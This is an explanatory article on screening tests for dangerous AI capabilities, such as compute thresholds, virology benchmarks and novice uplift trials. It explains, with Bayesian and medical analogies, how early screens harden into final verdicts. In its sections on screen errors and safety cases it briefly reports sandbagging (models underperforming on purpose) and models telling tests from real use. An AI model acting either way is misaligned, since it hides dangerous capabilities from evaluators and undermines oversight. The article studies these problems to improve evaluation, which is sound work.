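# When first-pass screening tests for dangerous AI capabilities become final verdicts

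## What is a screening test for dangerous AI capabilities, and how does it differ from a verdict?

A screening test for dangerous AI capabilities is a cheap, early measurement that AI companies and regulators use to decide which models experts should examine now and which can wait. It could be the amount of computing used to train a model, or the model's score on an automated virology quiz. Neither number can show by itself whether the model would help someone build a weapon. A mammogram is similar in that doctors use it to decide which patients need a biopsy, not to diagnose cancer.

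A screen is a quick, inexpensive measurement meant to trigger a slower, full assessment. The full assessment consists of red-teaming (in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model), studies with human participants, evaluation by outsiders, and a judgement of all the evidence together. The verdict is the decision that ends the assessment and determines what the developer may do with the model. Hardening happens when people come to treat the screen's result as the verdict. This can happen without an announcement, since a company can keep the word "preliminary" in its policy and still release every low-scoring model without further assessment.

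### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is something a model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, covers a wide range of these, including weapons development, cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and self-proliferation (a system's ability to spread itself).

The standard biological example is a model that would let people with little scientific training make or release a pathogen. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the safety policies of companies in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that published it. It finds that they use slight variations on one test, which is whether the model significantly helps non-experts obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. This difference is called uplift,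 meaning how much better people do at the harmful task with the model than without it. A model that only provides information found in a library book adds little uplift. Developers use different baselines for the comparison. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools of 2021. The Forum also concedes that "significant" has no agreed meaning, so developers have to use their judgement.

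In cybersecurity, the worry is that a model could find an exploitable flaw in real software and use it to attack, or run an operation from start to finish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes "high" cyber risk in roughly these terms and notes that some developers' evaluations no longer rule it out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders want that skill as much as attackers do, and the report leaves open which side will gain more from it.

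### Why most models never get a full assessment

Developers use screening tests first mainly to save time and money. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a developer can finish a set of automated benchmarks within days. A bottleneck assessment, which tests whether a model can supply the specific skills whose absence holds would-be attackers back, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if it finds something worrying.

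A threat simulation takes far more resources. Researchers recruit novices and give some of them access to the model and the rest only ordinary resources. Both groups attempt a safe substitute for the steps of an attack, and the researchers compare how often each succeeds. The Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that they are feasible, or even informative, for every model. It suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk and applying the results to representative models.

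A single assessment also goes out of date. The model can change between the version experts test and the version released. Users keep finding better prompts and tools, so months after launch they may be able to elicit an ability that nobody could elicit at first.

Even a completed trial may be narrow. The developer Reflection ran one for its model Beam with few participants, no laboratory work and a single pathogen. It measured how much Beam helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a virus, compared with another model, Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a slight safety advantage for Beam in the tested setting, and Reflection treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several. A full assessment also relies on proxies, since nobody can lawfully test whether a novice succeeds with a real weapon, but its proxies are much closer to that outcome than those of a screening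 test.

### The two-stage design

The usual solution to the cost problem is to test in two stages. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, briefly describes this approach and credits it to earlier work by Barrett and colleagues.

The first step is an open benchmark, a standard set of questions and answers that a developer can run on any model. One example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers knowledge related to what an attacker might look for in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If the score suggests high dual-use potential, meaning that the model could help an attacker as well as a scientist, the developer brings in a red team of experts to question the model at length. Raman and colleagues write that benchmarks are quick and cheap but "lack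 accuracy". They consider red-teaming more accurate because the experts work in private and can use details too sensitive for a public question set.

The score helps the developer decide where to assign its experts, and their findings help it decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. But the rule, as Raman and colleagues state it, covers only high scores, so a developer still has to decide what a low score means.

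The Frontier Model Forum describes a longer sequence of tests. A developer first compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. If that comparison leaves doubt, the developer tests for bottlenecks, and if the model gets past every bottleneck the experts can name, the developer runs a threat simulation. The Forum adds that, in practice, developers often run these steps in parallel or go back and forth between them.

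### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Every screen needs a cut-off, the score or quantity at which its result changes from negative to positive. People in the field more often say "threshold", and use the word for several different things. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds by what each measures and which decisions it is suited to.

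A compute threshold is set by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can measure that number fairly easily and forecast it before training starts. It is an indirect measure of risk, since more computing has tended to bring more capability, and more capability brings more risk. Koessler and colleagues would use the threshold only as a screen, to pick out models for scrutiny and for some precautions such as better security. They would not use it as a verdict, or in their terms a "risk acceptance criterion", which is a rule for when a risky activity may go ahead.

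A capability threshold describes an ability, such as enabling a novice to produce a pathogen. It is one step closer to harm, but it still leaves out how many people would want to misuse the model, whether they have the means, and how well prepared society is. Evaluators can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk, so Koessler and colleagues would make capability thresholds the key trigger for extra safety measures, including a pause.

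A risk threshold sets how much harm, at what probability, is too much. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might limit how much a system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Risk is the right quantity to limit in theory, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to inform decisions without determining them.

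A benchmark cut-off is a score that somebody chose to stand in for an ability. It belongs to none of the kinds above, but it is easy to confuse with a capability threshold. For example, "can help a novice make a pathogen" describes an ability, while "scores 70% on a virology quiz" is a measurement used as a proxy for it. Loose use of the word "threshold" adds to the confusion. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a threshold shows when a model warrants "deeper inspection" and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues define thresholds as the values above which extra safety measures become necessary. The same word thus covers both the start of an inquiry and a decision that should come at its end. The Forum's biosafety brief is clearer that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed the biosafety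 threshold, so developers should draw on several evaluations and other evidence.

### How a screen can be wrong

A screen's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless models it passes. A false negative is a dangerous model the screen passes, and a false positive is a harmless model it flags. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't give the chance that a flagged model is dangerous, because that chance also depends on how common dangerous models are.

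Compute thresholds produce both errors. The Frontier Model Forum points out that they can exclude small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. Benchmarks can also miss dangerous capabilities. A model may score low because it refuses to answer, deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), or is tested with too little effort at elicitation, the prompting, tools and further training that bring out its full ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go undetected before release.

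Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. This is often worthwhile in a two-stage process, because experts can correct a false positive at the second stage, although this takes some of their time, but they never see a false negative. The Frontier Model Forum therefore says that developers may err towards including too many models. Raman and colleagues go further for models whose weights anyone can download and alter, and suggest setting the cut-off perhaps halfway to human expert level.

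### Three forms of hardening

Picture a company with a simple two-stage process. Any model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations gets a biology benchmark of 300 questions. A model that scores 70% or more goes to a team of virologists for three weeks, and then into a trial with novices. The company has just trained a model called Heron. (The company, the model and the numbers are invented.)

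Heron scores 64% on the benchmark, a negative result. As a screening result, this means that examining Heron further isn't worth the virologists' time for now. Then a manager writes "no dangerous biological capability" in the release file, which treats the screening result as a verdict. Two months after release, users connect Heron to a search tool and a collection of laboratory protocols. With those it would score 78%, but nobody repeats the benchmark because the company considers the question closed.

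The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically skip further assessment of models they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad benchmarks, because the early screening "serves as sufficient evidence of lower risk". This is reasonable for a very weak model, which would be far short of any worrying ability even if the measurement error were large. The argument is weaker near the cut-off, where the Forum also warns that a small gain on a benchmark may reflect real progress towards danger. The frontier also moves. Raman and colleagues warn that if each new model need only match the models already available, the total risk can rise with every round of releases.

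**A positive result can be mistaken for proof of danger.** Suppose Heron had scored 76% at the outset. The test is designed to send a model with that score to the virologists. Instead, the company's board takes the score as a finding that Heron can help build a biological weapon, and permanently shelves it. The virologists might have found that Heron answers textbook questions well but misleads beginners as soon as an experiment fails. Or they might have confirmed the board's fear and shown which kinds of help the safeguards most needed to block. The board never learns which is true, and biologists who could have used Heron don't get to.

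During the three-week inquiry, the board could still restrict Heron, or release it with strong safeguards because nobody can rule the danger out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with strong safeguards for this reason in 2025. Such a precautionary designation treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold and leaves open whether it has.

**The screen's cut-off can be mistaken for the limit of all duties.** This time Heron's training takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the company's compute cut-off. The company never runs the benchmark on Heron, so there is no score to misread. The filter has only moved Heron further back in the queue. But the company uses the same cut-off for all its other duties, from protecting the model's weights against theft to handling reports of misuse, so nobody is responsible for any of them when a model is below 10²⁵ operations.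 The problem extends beyond company policy, because legislators have also attached duties to compute cut-offs.

The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who let models below a compute threshold skip assessment unless they have specialised capabilities, for instance because they were trained mainly on biological sequences. Heron's company has no such exception, even though Heron was trained mostly on viral genomes. When an outside researcher writes to say that Heron has solved a design problem that used to need a specialist, the letter goes to customer service, where staff have no one to pass it to.

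## When can a screening result settle the matter by itself?

In the invented case of Heron, a manager took a score of 64% as proof that the model had no dangerous biological capability. That reasoning would be sound if no dangerous model could score so low. If some could, the score only changes the probability that the model is dangerous, and the company has to consider both that probability and how much harm a mistake would do.

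### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Suppose that every model able to help build a biological weapon would score at least 70% on the benchmark. A score of at least 70% is then a necessary condition of danger, so Heron's 64% rules the danger out and the virologists don't need to test it. If Heron had scored 76%, that would not show that it was dangerous, since harmless models may reach 70% too.

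Now suppose that only dangerous models can reach 70%, though some dangerous models score lower. Reaching 70% is then a sufficient condition for being dangerous, so a score of 76% would prove that Heron is dangerous, but a score of 64% would not settle the question. If both conditions held, the benchmark would settle every case and the company would not need virologists.

AI developers have mostly relied on the necessary condition, using it in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reports that developers at the time rested their case mainly on inability, the claim that a system could not cause catastrophic harm even if nobody tried to stop it. They usually supported this claim with capability tests. In the approach described in *Safety Cases* (2024), a red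 team works out how someone could cause harm with the system, then designs proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them is also unable to carry out the harmful plans. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the same requirement to hacking challenges, which are adequate only if a model's failure to reach the threshold implies that the risk in question is of no concern.

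The argument in *Safety Cases* also requires that the system fail after developers have trained it on the tasks, and that this training reliably bring out its abilities. The system must stay incapable as it learns or changes during deployment, and the red team must be roughly as good as users at thinking of harmful plans. If any of these assumptions is false, a dangerous model can test negative. Goemans and colleagues discuss weak elicitation and sandbagging as causes, though they considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024.

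A low score is better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill when the test is easier than the real task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting such tests, gives the example of an imaginary developer who decides in advance how to interpret a laboratory troubleshooting quiz. A score below 60% counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. Science undergraduates score 60%, and multiple-choice questions are much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that does worse than the students is unlikely to be much help in the laboratory. A score of 60% or more counts only as minor evidence of the skill and leads to further testing, so only a low score can settle the matter.

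Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that capability tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. If a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but if it fails, they have no principled way to tell whether better elicitation would have let it succeed.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, give this idea a mathematical form. They place danger on a single scale and estimate a model's level by the highest level that any test detects. Tests aimed above the true level always fail, so the estimate can fall short of the truth but never exceed it. Let y be the model's true level, y* the threshold, and r(u) the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u. The chance that the tests miss the crossing is then

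exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

If r is 2 at every level (an invented figure), the tests miss a model half a unit past the threshold 37% of the time and a model two units past it less than 2% of the time. A negative result is therefore least reliable for models that have only just become dangerous.

A positive result proves that a model can do the task, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that an ability shown on a test may not carry over to real conditions, so the result leaves open whether the model can help cause harm. They also allow that a negative result could in principle clear a model of misuse risk if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, and that current evaluations don't yet meet that standard.

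### Two ways to get the logic backwards

If dangerous models score high and a particular model scores high, it doesn't follow that this model is dangerous. Concluding that it is treats a necessary condition as if it were sufficient, a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's high scores on biology and chemistry tests do not by themselves show that the model is dangerous. Google DeepMind's report compared its scores on six tests with those of earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although on one of the six the humans had taken a harder version. A model that could guide a novice to a weapon would presumably do about this well, but so might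 a model that is no use to a beginner in the laboratory, so inferring danger from the scores alone would be affirming the consequent.

The opposite mistake, denying the antecedent, treats a sufficient condition as if it were necessary. Even if any model that can exploit most of the software flaws in a test set is dangerous, a model that exploits few of them isn't necessarily safe. Barnett and Thiergart report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of flaw in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. When other researchers gave it better supporting software, known as scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) describes a jump of the same size on tests that Meta had run. Meta's conclusion that the model had no dangerous cyber capability turned out to be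 true, but the low scores were not a good reason to believe it.

A pass on a test meant to rule out danger can also be misread. It removes an argument for safety but doesn't show that the model is dangerous. AI Lab Watch quotes Anthropic's description of consistent success on certain hacking challenges as "likely a minimum requirement" for meaningful help with cyber operations. Success is therefore probably necessary for such help but may not be sufficient, and the company needs other evidence to say whether a model that succeeds is safe. Anthropic acknowledged this in biology when it reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been tested on a version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, that had become too easy to serve as a valid rule-out test. According to AI Lab Watch, the company's report on Claude 4 didn't repeat the point and placed the models below the threshold.

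Outsiders can catch such errors only if they know what each result was supposed to show. Reed and colleagues looked for this in reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none contained a concrete statement of what would prove the company's conclusions wrong.

### How likely is danger after a positive or a negative?

Real screens rarely meet either condition strictly, since most produce both false negatives and false positives. The practical question is then how probable danger is once the result is in, and Bayes' rule gives the answer. If p is the share of dangerous models before testing,

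chance of danger after a positive = (p × sensitivity) ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

chance of danger after a negative = [p × (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity].

The positive predictive value is the chance that a model with a positive result is dangerous, and the negative predictive value is the chance that a model with a negative result is harmless.

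If 5% of 200 models are dangerous, a screen with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 38 of the 190 harmless ones. If half the models are dangerous, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous models and 20 of the 100 harmless ones.

| | 5% of models dangerous | 50% of models dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged models | 47 (9 dangerous) | 110 (90 dangerous) |
| Chance of danger after a positive | 19% | 82% |
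| Cleared models | 153 (1 dangerous) | 90 (10 dangerous) |
| Chance of danger after a negative | 0.65% | 11% |

The screen is the same in both columns. When dangerous models are rare, four out of five alarms are false, but a negative result is almost always correct. When they are common, most alarms are real, and one in nine cleared models is dangerous. A company that got used to trusting negatives while its models were weak could keep trusting them after that was no longer justified.

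Likelihood ratios give the same figures more quickly. The ratio for a positive result is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, so a dangerous model is 4.5 times as likely as a harmless one to test positive. The ratio for a negative result is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity, here 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by the ratio for the result gives the odds after it. A 5% probability of danger is odds of 1 to 19, and a positive result raises the odds to 4.5 to 19, a probability of 19%.

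COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, has almost the same strength as this imaginary screen. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) puts its likelihood ratio for violent offences at 4.3. In data where 17.3% of defendants reoffended violently, on a broad definition, 47% of those flagged did so. The paper projects that this share would fall to 18% if 5% of all defendants reoffended violently, and to 8% if 2% did. At 2%, courts that detained people based on the score would detain 12 or 13 for each violent offence they prevented.

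When few models are dangerous, a poor screen can also look good. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) discusses a shoulder examination with 66% sensitivity and 36% specificity. Where 6% of patients have the injury, 94% are free of it before the examination. Among those who test negative, the figure is still 94%, so the test is nearly useless. Similarly, if cleared models have caused no harm, the reason may only be that dangerous models were rare.

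For AI, p is the hardest number to supply because nobody has a register of dangerous models to count. For a single new model, p can only be a judgement, before the test, of how likely the model is to be dangerous, based on its size, its training data and the performance of its predecessors. If Heron is much weaker than models that experts have already examined and found harmless, p is low and a score of 64% may be enough, but the same score leaves much more doubt if Heron is the most capable biology model yet built.

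### When a negative is good enough

A 0.65% chance of danger may be negligible or intolerable, depending on the stakes. Let C be the cost of a full assessment, including the delay to a harmless model, and L the loss from releasing a dangerous model unexamined. Assume for now that the full assessment never errs. If q is the chance of danger after a negative, releasing on the screen alone has an expected cost of q × L, and assessing the model costs C. Clearing on the screen alone therefore pays only if

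q < C/L.

Suppose a missed danger costs 100 times as much as an assessment, so L = 100C and the limit on q, the share of cleared models that are dangerous, is 1%. If 5% of all models are dangerous, q is 0.65% and the screen is good enough. Assessing all 153 cleared models would cost 153C and find one dangerous model, which saves only 100C. If half of all models are dangerous, q is 11%, far above the limit. Assessing the 90 cleared models would then cost 90C and save 1,000C. With these costs, the screen is good enough only if fewer than about 7.5% of models are dangerous.

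The factor of 100 is only an illustration and could be far too low for a pandemic. If L = 1,000C, the limit falls to 0.1%, and a negative screening result no longer justifies release even when 5% of models are dangerous.

The rule is similar to one in medicine, but simpler. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (2023) describes Pauker and Kassirer's "test threshold", the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between ruling the disease out and running another test. Their version also allows for errors in that further test.

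Doctors accept different chances of disease after a negative test, depending on the disease. Pewsner, Battaglia and colleagues (2004), in *Ruling a diagnosis in or out with “SpPIn” and “SnNOut”*, compare two tests that each left about a 3% chance of disease after a negative result. The first looked for early signs of kidney damage in men with diabetes, and the researchers accepted a negative as ruling the condition out because guidelines have these patients tested regularly anyway. The second looked for fluid in the abdomen, which often accompanies serious illness, so they considered 3% too high and wanted an ultrasound scan. A developer that can retest and withdraw a model is closer to the position of the diabetes doctor than one that publishes the model's weights, because, as Goemans and colleagues note, nobody can effectively take a published model offline after others have copied it.

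The same arithmetic applies to shelving a model because of a positive result. Let B be the benefit lost if the company shelves a harmless model. Shelving a flagged model without further assessment makes sense only if the chance that it is harmless is below C/B. If 5% of models are dangerous, that chance is 81%, so an assessment is worthwhile once B exceeds about 1.2C. Most commercial models are probably worth far more than that to their makers and users.

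A company can still make a precautionary designation in the meantime, much as doctors sometimes treat before they are certain. *How do physicians decide to treat* (2014) gives the example of a doctor who suspects a streptococcal infection in a patient with a sore throat. She can prescribe an antibiotic before confirming the diagnosis if she thinks infection is likely enough that the benefits of treatment outweigh the harms.

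### What a second test can and cannot repair

Since the experts never see a screen's false negatives, even a thorough second stage can't make up for them. Suppose that the full assessment finds 95% of the dangerous models that reach it. The screen sends on 90% of them, so the two stages together find

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855,

or 85.5%, which is less than either stage finds alone. Out of 1,000 dangerous models, the screen clears 100 and the experts miss 45 of the remaining 900. Better experts could recover the 45 but not the 100.

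*Time for a diagnostic sea-change* (2020), on tests for tropical diseases, gives the general formulas for such a sequence. The combined sensitivity is the product of the two tests' sensitivities. The combined specificity is the screen's specificity plus the fraction of harmless cases it wrongly flags multiplied by the second test's specificity. If the experts clear 95% of the harmless models that the screen flags, specificity rises from 80% to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 99%. This is why health services that test in sequence, such as for HIV, usually start with a highly sensitive test and give the more specific one only to people who test positive.

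The 85.5% figure assumes that the experts do equally well on all dangerous models, whether or not the screen flags them. They may do better on the flagged ones if the traits that make a model easy to flag also make it easy to diagnose. The total would then be higher, but it can't exceed the 90% of dangerous models that the screen flags.

A company can instead run several screens and send a model to the experts if any of them is positive. Two screens with 90% sensitivity would together miss only 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of dangerous models if their errors were unrelated. But there would be more false alarms, since specificity would fall from 80% to 64%.

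Errors are often related, though. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* (2017), a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the formula with a covariance term, which measures how far the two tests succeed and fail on the same cases:

combined sensitivity = 1 − [(1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + covariance],

where Se₁ and Se₂ are the sensitivities of the two tests. If two screens with 90% sensitivity miss exactly the same models, the covariance is 0.09 and the combined sensitivity is 90%, no better than one screen. With half that covariance it is 94.5%. The second screen would then catch 45% of the models that the first had missed, instead of 90%. The false alarms may still add up, so the company could pay for a second screen in expert time and gain little safety.

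AI screens can easily share a blind spot. Three virology quizzes run with the same weak prompts will all underrate a model that needs better ones, and a model that underperforms on purpose can do so on all three. None of them will cover a kind of attack that no evaluator has thought of. A company would learn more from a second screen that fails for different reasons, such as a hands-on task after further training, than from another quiz. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2025) notes that medical researchers commonly assume that tests' errors are unrelated, because this simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how tests depend on each other. Anyone who multiplies the miss rates of AI benchmarks makes the same assumption, and it is no better supported there.

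### Medicine's rules of thumb

Medical students learn two rules for deciding when a single test is enough. Under SnNOut ("sensitive, negative, out"), a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules the disease out. Under SpPIn ("specific, positive, in"), a positive result on a highly specific test rules it in. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) at Oxford suggests a specificity above about 95% for ruling in. The rules approximate the necessary and the sufficient condition, and they let a doctor skip the calculation.

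Each rule uses only one number, but the calculation needs three. Pewsner and colleagues examined tests that websites and a textbook had recommended under the rules. One set of criteria, recommended for ruling out Alzheimer's disease, had a sensitivity of 93% but a specificity of only 23%. Healthy people therefore seldom tested negative either, and a patient who tested negative still had a 25% chance of the disease. For ruling in, they cite an extra heart sound that has a specificity of 99% for heart failure. In general practice, where 16% of the patients studied had heart failure, hearing the sound raised the probability to only 77%. In a clinic where half the patients had heart failure, it would raise the probability to 95%.

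Baeyens and colleagues would drop both rules and use likelihood ratios. By a common convention, a ratio above 10 is strong evidence for a disease and one below 0.1 is strong evidence against it. The imaginary screen above has ratios of 4.5 and 0.125, so it meets neither threshold. It could still clear models when danger was rare, mostly because those models were already unlikely to be dangerous before they were screened.

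A test's sensitivity may itself be uncertain. One textbook treated the absence of swollen ankles as ruling out fluid in the abdomen, based on a study with 15 affected patients. Pewsner and colleagues calculated that the true sensitivity could be as low as 68%, in which case a patient with a negative result would still have a 15.8% chance of disease. AI screens have the same problem. Nobody has 10 models known to be dangerous to test a screen on, and even if a screen flagged all 10, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still extend down to 69%.

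The rules can work. Pewsner and colleagues describe a locum doctor who used both on a teacher with a sprained ankle. He found no tenderness in the bones and correctly ruled out a fracture without an X-ray. A review of 27 studies supports using the test this way in many settings. He had also smelt alcohol on her breath, so he asked her four standard questions about drinking. She answered yes to two, which a website listed as enough to rule in an alcohol problem. But her regular doctor, who had known her for over ten years, explained that she drank moderately and was rather anxious about her health.

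A textbook had given the drinking questionnaire the same status, citing a study that followed up only a fraction of the people who tested negative. When researchers count unexamined negatives as healthy, they overestimate the share of cases the test finds. Similarly, an AI company that sends only flagged models to its experts will record no false negatives, because nobody examines the models it cleared.

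## How well do cheap tests track real danger?

To find out how often a screen is wrong, researchers have to measure what people can do when given the models. The largest public trial of this kind in biology used models that had already scored well on the standard benchmarks.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They were given up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the study but had no authority over its design.

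The five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless stand-in virus and measured RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

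The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other measurements mostly favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

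Because so few people had finished, the researchers later pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, though under the model there is an 85.5% probability that AI helped.

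The trial had much less statistical power than its designers had planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is too low for a negative result to show that the models are safe.

The trial also can't show what novices could do with the models of late 2026. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and other models of that generation, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. They had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case, or what people could do with additional tools built around a model.

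The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Newer systems specialised in biology make fewer such mistakes, so some of the obstacles may already be smaller. Better written advice may help less with manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells and judge whether they are healthy.

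### The same generation on the Virology Capabilities Test

The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions are about fixing problems in complex virology procedures, and often include an image to interpret. They are designed so that nobody can simply look up the answers.

Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialities, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). By June 2025, AI models had exceeded that score. Yet a trial in which novices used models of that generation in a real laboratory found no significant increase in the share who finished.

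Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write the benchmark's questions in technical language, and an expert using a model can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. A novice may be unable to do either. If that is the main reason, the score overstates how much the model helps a beginner.

The other explanation is that participants didn't use the models as well as they could have. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. In that case, the trial understates what a more practised user could achieve. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, though, which suggests that more use alone would not have been enough. Both explanations may be partly true, and the trial can't show how much each contributed.

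Scores on the test are also comparable only if the developers used the same questions. Reflection tested its model Beam on the 107 text-only questions and left out the 172 that need images. *Beam Model Technical Report* places Beam among the highest-performing models on this subset and warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test.

### Can a benchmark score predict uplift?

There is little evidence beyond this one trial. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public studies of how much AI models help people with harmful tasks. It defines uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means no help. Five of the studies provide a ratio, and the table shows these five alongside the laboratory trial.

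| Study | Task | Participants | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Draft plans to acquire a bioweapon | Not stated | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, report on Claude 4 | Draft plans to acquire a bioweapon | Not stated | Opus 4: 2.5; Sonnet 4: 1.7; Sonnet 3.7: 1.5 |
| Anthropic, report on Claude Opus 4.5 | Reconstruct a virus | Not stated | Opus 4.5: 1.97; Opus 4: 1.82; Sonnet 3.7: 1.32 |
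| OpenAI | Research tasks for creating a biological threat | 100 people | 1.15 |
| Study of attack planning | Plan a bioweapons attack | 15 teams | 0.94 |
| Hong and colleagues | Typical laboratory task | 153 people | About 1.4 |

Vaccaro and colleagues mark only two of these ratios as statistically significant, the 2.1 and the 2.5 for Opus 4. The ratios also measure different things. The 2.5 means that graders gave higher marks to written plans by people who had the model, while the laboratory figure of 1.4 refers to the chance of completing a physical task. The task matters even for a single model, since Opus 4 has a ratio of 2.5 in one of Anthropic's studies and 1.82 in another.

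Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to use such studies to calibrate cheap tests. Researchers would take models that have both benchmark scores and a measured uplift ratio, and fit an equation of the form

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the weight that best fits the data. For a new model, a developer would put in the benchmark scores and get a forecast of uplift. It could then keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast exceeded a set limit.

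This would let a company estimate from a model's score of 70% on a virology quiz how much the model would help a novice. But the proposal is untested, and the existing data would support it poorly. Estimating even two or three weights would require results from many models on the same task, whereas the studies above differ in task, scoring and size. Vaccaro and colleagues consider the current evidence "too sparse and methodologically inconsistent" to inform policy with confidence.

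OpenAI has made a comparison closer to the one needed, though it covers models' behaviour rather than their abilities. *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings in tests and in real use. Models that scored better on the test tended to do better in real use, although some respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. If capability tests are similar, a benchmark could rank models in the right order and still put a particular model on the wrong side of a cut-off.

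### What outsiders made of the companies' biology tests

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI in June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as the reviewers knew, four other companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

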